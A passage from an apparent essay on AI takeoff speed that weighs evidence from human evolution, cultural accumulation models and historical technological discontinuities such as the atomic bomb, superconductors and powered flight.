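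He also says that in chess and Go, machines took only a few years to get from first beating a professional to beating everyone. This is right for Go but not for chess. The computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in 1988, nine years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov and 18 years before a program on the Swedish list passed Kasparov's peak rating. Alexander's median of four years is between the times for the two games, and his one-in-four chance of more than ten years allows for a transition as slow as the one in chess.

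He expects adoption to be slower, mostly because of regulation and the difficulty of fitting AI into companies. He gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. In most of the futures he considers, AI therefore passes the top experts while people still hold many of the jobs it could already do.

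## Does human evolution show a threshold?

The best-known evidence that general ability can arrive abruptly comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor between five and seven million years ago. A human brain is now about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and most of its parts have counterparts in the chimpanzee brain. The two species differ far more in their effect on the world. At most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees live in African forests, while the eight billion people alive today are spread across every continent, and a few people have walked on the Moon.

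Advocates of a generality threshold infer from human evolution that a modest change in design can take a mind from useless to dominant, and that AI could make the same leap. Yudkowsky points out that no other primate can drive a car with even ten times a human's accident rate, and that chimpanzees don't build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Gradualists answer that evolution did not select for usefulness, or that the leap came from knowledge passed between people rather than from a better brain.

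Comparing humans with living chimpanzees makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because every species in between is extinct. *Homo erectus* had a brain of intermediate size and spread from Africa into Asia, and Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. We therefore have to judge how sudden the change was from what these ancestors and cousins left behind.

### Three million years of stone tools

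Stone tools are the only technology that has survived from the whole period. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest known tools to about 3.3 million years ago, at Lomekwi in Kenya. Hominins, the members of the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees, were striking sharp flakes from hand-held stones by 2.9 million years ago and making handaxes by about 1.75 million. They certainly used fire by 780,000 years ago and wooden spears by 400,000. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the skill.

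In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date the start of cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. They counted the different steps it took to make a tool. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, list 33 possible steps, such as turning the stone, grinding it, or pressing flakes off instead of striking them. They used published descriptions of tools to identify which steps the makers had used, following a codebook that fixed what counted as evidence. Each step counts once, however often it was repeated.

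They then needed to know how complex a tool could be without cumulative culture. As guides, they used the technology of other primates, experiments with inexperienced toolmakers, and random flaking. Some chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo fish for termites with brush-tipped sticks, which take up to six steps to make and maintain. In *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, Moore and Perston (2016) chose at random where to strike a stone next and still produced handaxes and other forms that archaeologists had often taken as signs of planning. In *Flake production*, Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) observed Brazilian capuchins making sharp flakes by accident while trying to crack nuts.

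ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results for three periods.

| Period | Steps needed to make a tool | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | far above it at the top |

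The longest sequence grew by one step in 1.2 million years and then by 11 steps in 600,000 years, about 22 times as fast but still only about one step every 55,000 years. The change looks like a kink, but three such wide periods are too few to distinguish a kink from smooth acceleration. Passing a fixed baseline doesn't settle the question either, because complexity that grew steadily would also pass it at some point.

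The sample is also uneven. Paige and Perreault say that most of their sites date from the last few thousand years and that none are in Asia, South America or West Africa. A larger sample will usually include both longer and shorter sequences, even if nothing has changed. But the shortest sequence rose from one step to five, so uneven sampling can't easily explain the whole trend. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* uses independent evidence to place the earliest cumulative culture in roughly the same period, between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, because experiments suggest that people could hardly learn to make the tools of that time alone or just by watching.

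### Was there a human revolution?

The standard view among archaeologists used to be that the threshold was much later and sharper, with art, ornaments and advanced tools appearing almost together about 50,000 years ago. *Expanding the causal menu* recalls this as an "explosion" or "revolution" in Europe. The archaeologist Richard Klein places the change in Africa instead. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* summarises his view that a favourable genetic mutation altered the brain and modern behaviour followed abruptly between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Such a mutation would closely parallel a single missing insight in AI.

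McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that the apparent explosion came from researchers looking mainly at Europe. Tens of thousands of years earlier, people in Africa were already making blades and bone tools, trading over long distances, fishing and processing pigments. These practices appeared at sites far apart in space and time, whereas a single mutation behind them all should have produced them together. They concluded that people developed the practices gradually in Africa and later took them elsewhere.

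More recent work has moved away from both a single revolution and a single gradual rise. Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence in *The revolution that still isn't* and found that innovations appeared, lasted and disappeared at different times in different regions. They found no point at which a full set of modern behaviours appeared together.

However, Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, cite Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether symbolic objects seem to multiply after 45,000 years ago only because older ones have decayed, and concluded that the increase was real. Making more of these objects is compatible with earlier, scattered inventions, so the increase doesn't restore the case for Klein's mutation. Colagè and d'Errico also mention that some present-day African foragers leave few lasting traces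 of symbolic behaviour, which makes a lack of ancient symbols weak evidence that people lacked the ability.

In their own study, they examined how people must have taught each other 103 Stone Age skills and customs. For each one, they identified the simplest form of teaching that would have been enough to pass it on, ranging from watching at a distance to explaining something that isn't happening at the time. They infer that hominins could explain things to each other by 600,000 years ago, perhaps by combining gestures and words, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was a "tipping point" for modern language. Their classifications rest on judgement, although they checked them with specialists and changed only 12% as a result.

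The proposed turning points are therefore spread over more than half a million years, and none coincides with the enormous effect on the world that makes the chimpanzee comparison striking. Our species is about 300,000 years old, farming began about 12,000 years ago, and most of the growth in population and energy use has come in the last three centuries, with no increase in brain size. If a biological threshold made these changes possible, people crossed it long before the results were visible.

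### When does knowledge begin to pile up?

Models of culture offer a reason for the delay. Suppose each generation passes on a share *p* of its skills and invents *n* new ones. The stock of skills levels off at *n*/(1 − *p*), where losses equal inventions. That is 10*n* if *p* is 0.9, 100*n* if *p* is 0.99, and 1,000*n* if *p* is 0.999. A small improvement in copying can therefore separate a species with a few traditions from one with a rich culture.

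That is sensitivity rather than a threshold, since the stock always settles at some level, and that level rises smoothly with *p*. The stock also grows slowly over time. Starting from nothing, it takes about 7, 69 and 693 generations to get halfway to these three levels. At 25 years per generation, 693 generations is about 17,000 years.

A true threshold appears if old skills lead to new ones. If each existing skill gives rise to *c* new skills per generation, through improvement or combination, the stock settles at *n*/(1 − *p* − *c*) as long as *p* + *c* is below 1. With *c* at 0.02, the stock settles at 33*n* when *p* is 0.95 and at 100*n* when *p* is 0.97. Once *p* reaches 0.98, there is no limit, because people create skills from old ones at least as fast as they lose them. Growth just past the threshold is still slow. At *p* = 0.99, the stock eventually grows by 1% a generation, doubling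 about every 1,700 years.

Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated the build-up of culture in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. In their model, small changes in how faithfully individuals copied each other could cause culture to start accumulating. Combining and modifying existing traits had less effect, and inventing entirely new ones had almost none. Their result favours the view that human culture began to accumulate because people became better at keeping knowledge, rather than because they became much more inventive.

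Copying accuracy also limits how complicated a tradition can be. Suppose each expert has two pupils, and a pupil copies each step correctly with probability *q*. A skill with *L* steps survives only if 2*q*^*L* is at least 1. At 90% accuracy, the longest skill that survives has six steps. Accuracy only has to rise to a little over 96% for an 18-step skill to survive. The longest sequences in the first and last rows of the stone-tool table have six and 18 steps, respectively. The two pupils and 90% accuracy are arbitrary, but the example shows that complexity could triple without a dramatic change in the brain.

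Population can also be the critical quantity. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich assumed that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and a larger group contains more of these lucky few. The average skill changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much learners vary, and *N* is the number of learners. Skill erodes below a critical population and accumulates above it. If α is five times β, the critical population is 83 people. If α is seven times β, it is 616, and at ten times it is about 12,400. Difficult skills therefore need far more people to sustain them than easy ones.

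Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants later stopped making bone tools and catching fish, although critics doubt that isolation was the reason. In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), Powell, Shennan and Thomas extended the model to groups that exchange members. They found that more contact between groups had much the same effect as a larger population. They also estimated from genetic data that Europe 45,000 years ago was about as densely populated as Africa had been when modern behaviour first appeared there, so its later appearance in Europe needn't reflect any change in the brain.

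Whether population matters this much depends on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines it by how closely the parts of a skill depend on each other, rather than by the number of parts. By this measure, striking a flake took four nested levels of action in the earliest widespread stone technology and six in late handaxe-making. When the models use this definition, population matters much less.

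Brain growth and cultural growth may also have reinforced each other. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) simulated animals that could learn for themselves or from others. Larger brains held more useful knowledge but took more resources to grow and run. In most conditions, brains stopped growing once the extra knowledge no longer made up for the extra resources. Under a narrow set of conditions, including accurate copying, larger brains held more knowledge to share, which in turn favored still larger brains, and both grew rapidly.

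Key describes similar loops in the body. For instance, cutting tools gave access to better food, which could support a larger brain capable of more complex foraging. He cautions that it is often impossible to tell which change came first, and that some of the loops are based on reasoning rather than data. If the loops were real, culture caused part of the brain's growth, and it is misleading to treat that growth as a small design change that caused everything else.

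### Apes, children and bumblebees

Experiments with living animals help show what the difference is. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got 74% right, while both kinds of ape got only about a third right.

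This pattern suggests that humans start out better at learning from others, and gain much of their remaining advantage through that learning. But it is weak evidence about adults, whose brains and reasoning have had many more years to develop. The social tests may also have favoured children, because they interacted with an adult of their own species and had grown up among people who point at things.

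Dean and colleagues (2012) tested accumulation directly, using a puzzle box with three stages, each giving a better reward than the last. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children had taught and copied one another and shared rewards, which the chimpanzees rarely did.

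More recent findings have narrowed the gap. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that none of them managed to open in three months. After the researchers trained two chimpanzees to demonstrate, 14 others learned to open it. In a study by Bridges and colleagues (2024), bumblebees failed to solve a two-step puzzle on their own in up to 24 days, but five of 15 learned the solution from trained bees. People had to teach the first animals in both studies, but other animals then learned from them what they had not discovered on their own.

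Chimpanzee culture may even build up a little in the wild. Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared chimpanzee populations' genetic links with their tools and found that populations linked by past migration tended to share the most complex toolkits. However, *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that chimpanzees have built on earlier inventions to get beyond tools with three parts. Morgan and Feldman (2024) propose that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates.

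This evidence fits the model in which *p* + *c* has a critical value. Other species have the ingredients of cumulative culture but not enough of them, so their traditions settle at a low level. The evidence fits less well with the idea that humans have a mental mechanism that other species lack entirely.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano objects to the chimpanzee analogy because natural selection did not favour the abilities that now make humans powerful. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at science would not have had more offspring. In a passage that Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano adds that evolution does not select traits for their benefit to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology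 could therefore have gone unused for millions of years, and evolution could make them quickly once circumstances favoured them. AI companies, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so they should adopt each improvement as soon as it becomes available.

Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason why AI might develop differently from humans but doesn't show that AI's path will be smooth. He grants that the curve should look somewhat different when designers aim at generality. But natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it still gave humans many new abilities at once. He concludes that small changes with very large effects must exist, whether or not anyone is looking for them, and that AI developers could come across one too.

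The fossil and tool record partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. If Key is right about the loops, selection favoured toolmaking and social learning for more than two million years before our species appeared. Evolution was then improving something fairly close to usefulness, and brains and tools developed step by step, though at an increasing rate, roughly as Christiano's account predicts. Yudkowsky can reply that these steps led to creatures with little effect on the planet until the very end. But early *Homo sapiens* also had little effect, with the same brain that people have now, so the final surge in human impact is poor evidence for a sudden improvement in the brain.

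The AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims and questions both. The first is that human abilities would have grown gradually if evolution had selected for culture all along. This depends on whether the simple changes would also have worked in smaller brains. If a lemur with a talent for imitation gains almost nothing because its brain can't store or use much knowledge, selecting for culture earlier would not have made the growth of abilities more gradual. The second is that AI developers will keep selecting for whatever matters most, which they can do only if they know what it is. Today's tests reward finished code and correct answers, and an ability that helps only when many AI systems work together for months might score badly on them.

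Ngo calls these arguments speculative and says working through them moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He also points out that even Christiano's "continuous" scenario is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### A channel that AI already has

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, rejects the analogy for a different reason in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution shapes a brain's basic design and its ways of learning, but an animal acquires most of its detailed skills during its own life. When it dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost, and its young start again. Once human parents and neighbours could pass on most of what they knew, each generation started closer to where the previous one had stopped. Pope argues that this caused the leap, and that it could do so because almost all learning had previously been lost.

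AI training has no such waste to eliminate. Developers adjust a model directly, keep the result and can copy it perfectly, so *p* is already 1 in the simple model. Language models also start from an enormous written record of human culture. Pope concludes that AI can't repeat the human leap by discovering culture. He still thinks progress could be fast in other ways, for example if AI systems take over AI research or seek out their own training data.

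Pope's account fits the evidence better than the idea of a sudden change in the brain. It explains why children outdo apes mainly in social learning, and why the greatest effects came long after brains stopped growing. His conclusion about AI is less certain, because language models have so far learned mainly while developers train them. A model that works out how to fix an unusual fault for one user generally doesn't retain that lesson for the next user, and its thousands of copies don't pool what they find. If developers found a reliable way for all the copies to keep and combine such lessons, which AI does not fully have today, the gain could be large, although companies have an obvious incentive to build weak versions first.

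### How much can one case show?

Human evolution shows that a modest change in biology can be followed by an enormous change in a species' effect on the world. It is much harder to show that AI is likely to follow the same course, because there is only one case and everyone who studies it is a product of it. Any species that asks why it came to dominate its planet must already have done so, however rare such a rise is, so observers can't infer from their own existence that crossing such a threshold is easy. They can still learn something from how the rise happened, but researchers chose what to measure after they knew the outcome. The shape and date of the rise differ depending on whether they measure brain volume, tool complexity, symbolic objects or population.

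Christiano also argues that a leap in human evolution would be only limited evidence for an abrupt path in AI. The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one theory than under another. If someone who had never heard of humans gave a 25% chance to Christiano's story, in which evolution makes a leap for reasons that don't apply to AI, then a leap had at least a 25% chance of occurring even if AI progress is smooth. The leap can therefore favour an abrupt path for AI by a factor of four at most, which would raise a 20% belief in that path to 50%. The factor would be smaller for someone who found Christiano's story more plausible, or who gave Pope's explanation a separate chance of being right.

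Human evolution is even less useful for estimating speed. AI research is about 70 years old, and the human lineage is about six million. If the break in human evolution came with handaxes and *Homo erectus*, 1.8 million years ago, the time since then is equivalent to 21 years of AI's history. If it came when tools grew too complex for one person to invent, the equivalent is seven years. It is seven months using Klein's date and seven weeks using the start of farming.

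## Were past technological breaks preceded by smooth trends?

The history of technology has many more cases than human evolution, often with figures for the years before and after a break. AI Impacts spent several years collecting such cases to find out how common abrupt progress is and when it happens.

### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from people who answered questions online, and others from image searches for graphs with sudden rises. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the project offered $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers then looked for data on a measurable quantity, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and compared each new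 record with the trend up to that point. They defined the size of a jump as the number of years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress, minus the years that had passed since the last record.

If a break is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, the same rise counts as a much larger break from a slow trend than from a fast one. Suppose a metric grows 2% a year and then rises 50% at once. At the old rate, that rise would have taken ln 1.5 / ln 1.02 = 20.5 years, so it counts as a jump of about 20 years. It would count as 81 years if the metric had been growing 0.5% a year, and as only four if it had been growing 10% a year.

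Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events caused "robust" jumps equal to more than a century of progress at previous rates. A jump counted as robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 100 |
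| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
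| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | Ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The project's main page, AI Impacts (2015), which the researchers updated until 2021, counts 14 such jumps in 12 (32%) of the 38 trends they examined. They describe this percentage as a loose upper bound on the share of technologies that progress abruptly, because they were looking for dramatic cases and rewarded people who found them.

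The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers expect. The Great Eastern was 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the sizes of British warships fitted a hyperbola better, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following the hyperbola, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

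The choice of metric matters just as much. The 2,085-year jump for the first transatlantic telegraph applies only to short messages. The telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

Gradualists can draw some support from the survey, because jumps were less common in trends that tracked a product's overall performance. The six trends of this kind contained two jumps of more than ten years, neither of them more than a century. The 16 trends for single features of products, such as the size of ships, contained 73 jumps of more than ten years. Christiano expects this pattern because people compete harder to improve performance than to improve a secondary feature, but six trends are too few to establish it.

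### Explosives before and after 1945

Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to double twice in power, going from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, released as much energy as about 4,500 times its own weight in TNT, which added another 11 doublings at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend.

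The old trend tracked explosive power per kilogram, the same quantity that jumped with the atomic bomb. But it covered only chemical explosives, which release energy by rearranging atoms, while the bomb released energy by splitting them. The signs of a coming break were in nuclear physics, which was advancing quickly. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy estimated that radioactive change released at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical reaction, and possibly a million times as much. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and within months several laboratories found that each split atom released more than one new neutron, as a chain reaction requires. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a five-kilogram bomb could equal several thousand tons of dynamite.

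For forty years, an informed observer could therefore have known roughly how large the break would be if it came, but not whether it would come. Even in 1939, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. By 1940, an observer who knew of Frisch and Peierls's calculation had good reason to expect a bomb, although the figures for explosives did not change until 1945. Secrecy kept almost everyone else from learning about it before the bombs fell.

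Nuclear weapons are a popular analogy for threshold models because a chain reaction needs a critical mass, but AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The critical mass helps explain why no weak version came first, since a lump of uranium below that mass doesn't explode. A threshold can therefore make a break abrupt without making it large, and the bomb's effect depended on the energy gap as well.

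The break disappears when the measure is cost. Building one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the figure to about $111,000. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, although that price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts considers cost especially important because theories of continuous progress predict smooth trends more strongly for cost than for power per kilogram. In the 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky objected that a graph of destruction per dollar could make even the atomic bomb look like business as usual. Christiano answered that the bomb was a more extreme case than almost any other technology. Even so, he thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have made it a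 significant improvement per dollar, but not an absurdly large one. Yudkowsky's objection has merit, because a government that wants to destroy a city with a single aircraft cares about power per kilogram as well as price.

### Superconductors before and after 1986

A superconductor conducts electricity without resistance below some critical temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, at about 4 kelvin, or 4 degrees above absolute zero. Researchers then found materials that worked at gradually higher temperatures. The record reached about 23 K in 1973 and still stood in 1986. The leading theory seemed to rule out superconductivity much above 30 K.

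In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 K, and the next year other researchers reached 93 K with a related one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* equates the first advance to 26 years of progress at the previous rate and the second to 140 years. The second advance raised the record by 58 K, when it had been rising by 0.41 K a year. Progress was also faster afterwards, averaging 5.7 K a year.

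The smooth trend measured the same quantity that later jumped, but it gave no useful warning. Theory made forecasts worse by leading people to expect a ceiling just below the break. Superconducting oxides provided a weak hint. Most record holders had been metals and alloys, but the best temperature for oxides rose from below 1 K in 1964 to about 13 K in 1975. Extending that trend would have suggested that oxides might overtake metals. Bednorz and Müller hoped they would, but few others thought a material still 10 degrees behind was worth pursuing. The 35 K ceramic was a much clearer warning, but it came less than a year before the larger jump.

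This is a better precedent for Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm than the bomb, because a small group found it in a neglected class of materials without a large budget. It is a poor precedent for a sudden effect on the world, because a superconductor needs more than a high transition temperature to be useful. The new ceramics were brittle and hard to make into wire, and hospital scanners still mostly use magnets made with older niobium alloys.

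### Powered flight

On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' Flyer made four flights, the longest of which covered about 260 metres. In every earlier year, the distance flown by powered, piloted aeroplanes under control had been zero. AI Impacts' method can't measure a jump from zero because there is no earlier rate to compare it with. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore excludes such beginnings from its claim that large jumps are rare. This exclusion is a serious gap for anyone who thinks general intelligence will also start from nothing.

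Other trends were under way before the first flight in 1903. Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the crucial one was the improvement in engines' power-to-weight ratio. He guessed that flight would have come soon after engines matched the muscles of birds on this measure, and then had an assistant collect figures for old engines. In those figures, the ratio improved over time and reached the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flight. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who flew first but did not determine the decade in which it happened.

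The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Kokotajlo chose the variable already knowing when people first flew, and many of his early figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes old steam engines look worse than they were. Samuel Langley's failure shows that a good engine wasn't enough. His team's engine was more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' at a similar weight, but its aircraft fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Flyer flew. The Wrights had spent years learning to control gliders. An observer therefore needed to follow both engines and gliders, and even then the date was hard to guess. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother people would not fly for fifty years.

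Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers against the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology always comes first. He says they built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that "flew but 80% slower". Christiano answers that the Flyer itself was the worse version, since aeroplanes had to improve a great deal before they mattered to anyone else. Later airspeed data supports Christiano. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one jump between 1903 and 1976 that equalled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, a 19-year jump in 1956.

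Aviation did break one trend abruptly, 16 years after the Wright Flyer first flew in 1903. Until then, ships had held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, and the best liners were improving slowly. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace attributes the jump to a threshold in range. Aeroplanes couldn't cross until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were much faster than the Flyer. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which the best liners averaged in 1909, so an aeroplane that could have crossed at that speed in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

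Someone who plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump in Atlantic crossing speed and its approximate size, even though earlier crossings showed no sign of it. Grace says the same of the first intercontinental missile, because a rocket that coasts most of the way has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. A similar jump could happen in AI if systems improve steadily at many tasks but companies can't use them for a whole job until they pass some level of reliability.

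### Penicillin, a famous break that was smooth

Penicillin came into wide use in the 1940s, and many people regard it as one of the great breaks in medicine. Syphilis was one of its main early uses, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in American syphilis deaths or cases. Deaths fell a great deal in that period, but they fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in broad use.

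Before penicillin, doctors treated syphilis with mercury, and then with an effective arsenic compound nicknamed the "magic bullet". Some later also gave patients malaria deliberately, because the fever killed the infection. Penicillin doesn't appear to have cured many more of the patients who completed their treatment, but it was far less unpleasant, so more patients probably did complete it. Penicillin was therefore the latest in a series of rapid improvements, much as Christiano expects of technologies that many people badly want.

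The finding is limited because deaths also depend on public health campaigns and on how many people become infected, so they measure a drug's quality only indirectly. AI Impacts did not study the effectiveness of treatment thoroughly. The break could also have been sharper for other infections, although sulfa drugs came before penicillin for many of them too.

### The Industrial Revolution as a kink

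Grace found a fairly sharp kink in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one kink coincided with a jump. The printing press is an example of a kink without a clear jump. According to AI Impacts, the number of books produced in Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it.

The Industrial Revolution was the largest change of trend in economic history. For thousands of years before it, the income of an ordinary person rose and fell but showed little lasting growth. By the late nineteenth century, income per person in the industrial countries was growing by 1% a year or more, and it has kept growing since. Incomes did not jump on any particular date. In 1798, Thomas Malthus published his theory that population growth would always cancel gains in living standards. The theory described most of the past well, but it soon stopped being true of Britain.

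The economist Oded Galor developed unified growth theory to explain both the long stagnation and its end with a single model. In the version he published with David Weil in 2000, better farming makes people richer at first, but they respond by having more children, and because land is limited, income per person falls back. If technology improves by 10%, the population eventually grows by about 10% and each person is no better off. But more people have more ideas, so technology improves slightly faster in each generation.

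Education creates the threshold because schooling helps people adapt to new technology, so it is worthwhile only if technology changes quickly enough. Parents have many children and educate few of them until the pace of change passes a critical level. They then start to invest in education, educated people speed up technological change, and faster change makes education even more valuable. Families later become smaller, so improvements in technology raise incomes instead of population.

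In this model, population is a better indicator of the coming change than income per person, which stays flat. Michael Kremer's widely used figures put world population at 170 million in the year 1, 265 million in 1000, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800. Over these three periods, the growth rate therefore rose from about 0.04% a year to 0.09% and then 0.25%. An observer in 1750 with population figures that nobody had at the time could have seen growth accelerating, but would have had no obvious way to work out where the threshold was.

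Galor built the theory to fit events that had already happened, so the fit is only weak evidence for it. English literacy also rose little in the first decades of industrialisation, and British families did not become much smaller until the 1870s. Galor answers that education mattered mainly in the later phase of industrialisation, but this makes it less plausible that education caused the initial acceleration.

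Revised estimates by economic historians also make the kink look much less sharp. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts reduced this to about 0.5% in 1985. Cotton had grown extremely fast, but it made up less than 3% of industrial output in 1770, so its growth at first added little to the total. The small AI sector in the test of Christiano's growth criterion also adds little to total growth at first, for the same reason.

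Later work also dated the start earlier. Estimates in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, imply that income per person grew about 0.7% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century, 0.2% in the first half of the eighteenth, 0.4% in the second half, and 0.7% again in the first half of the nineteenth. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found that English productivity hardly grew before 1600, grew slowly for the next two centuries, and sped up after about 1810. On this evidence, the transition took at least 200 years. That is abrupt compared with the ten thousand years since farming began, but the change would have been hard to notice within one lifetime.

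The Industrial Revolution may have been part of one long acceleration rather than a separate break. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* observes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. However, estimates of ancient output are largely population figures multiplied by a guess at what each person needed to survive, so they are weak evidence for choosing between one smooth curve and several periods with different growth rates.

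A break can also be much sharper for people who aren't taking part in it. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, objected that even the Industrial Revolution looks continuous if someone plots the right number afterwards. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether progress in ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan.

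### How often do trends break, and does AI belong with them?

Sempere tried to remove the bias in AI Impacts' survey by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for abrupt change. He judged that 19 had probably jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the 50 technologies). If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, about 8% of technologies have had a large, robust jump. He rounded this to 10% and estimated that a technology of this kind has about a 1% chance per year of making its jump. These are one person's judgements after brief reading, and one reader pointed out that a broad category such as robotics is more likely to include a jump because it contains many technologies.

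For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30% chance that it ever has such a jump and, if it does, a 2% chance per year. Together these give a chance of about 5% over any ten years, though he said he had no principled way of choosing them. The base rate also fits AI badly, because it is based on jumps measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. On a metric that doubles every year, a rise as large as the atomic bomb's would be a jump of only 11 years, and a hundred-year jump would require about a 10³⁰-fold increase. The rate of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about smaller jumps that would still transform the world, and no direct evidence about kinks, which the AI Futures Project expects.

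Christiano compares AI to computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and genome sequencing, which all began in a weak form and became important as large industries improved them. He summarised Yudkowsky's view as "AI will be like nuclear weapons", which is the most extreme comparison Christiano finds plausible. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright Flyer was just as good an example, and that he worries about AI because he expects it to differ from earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons.

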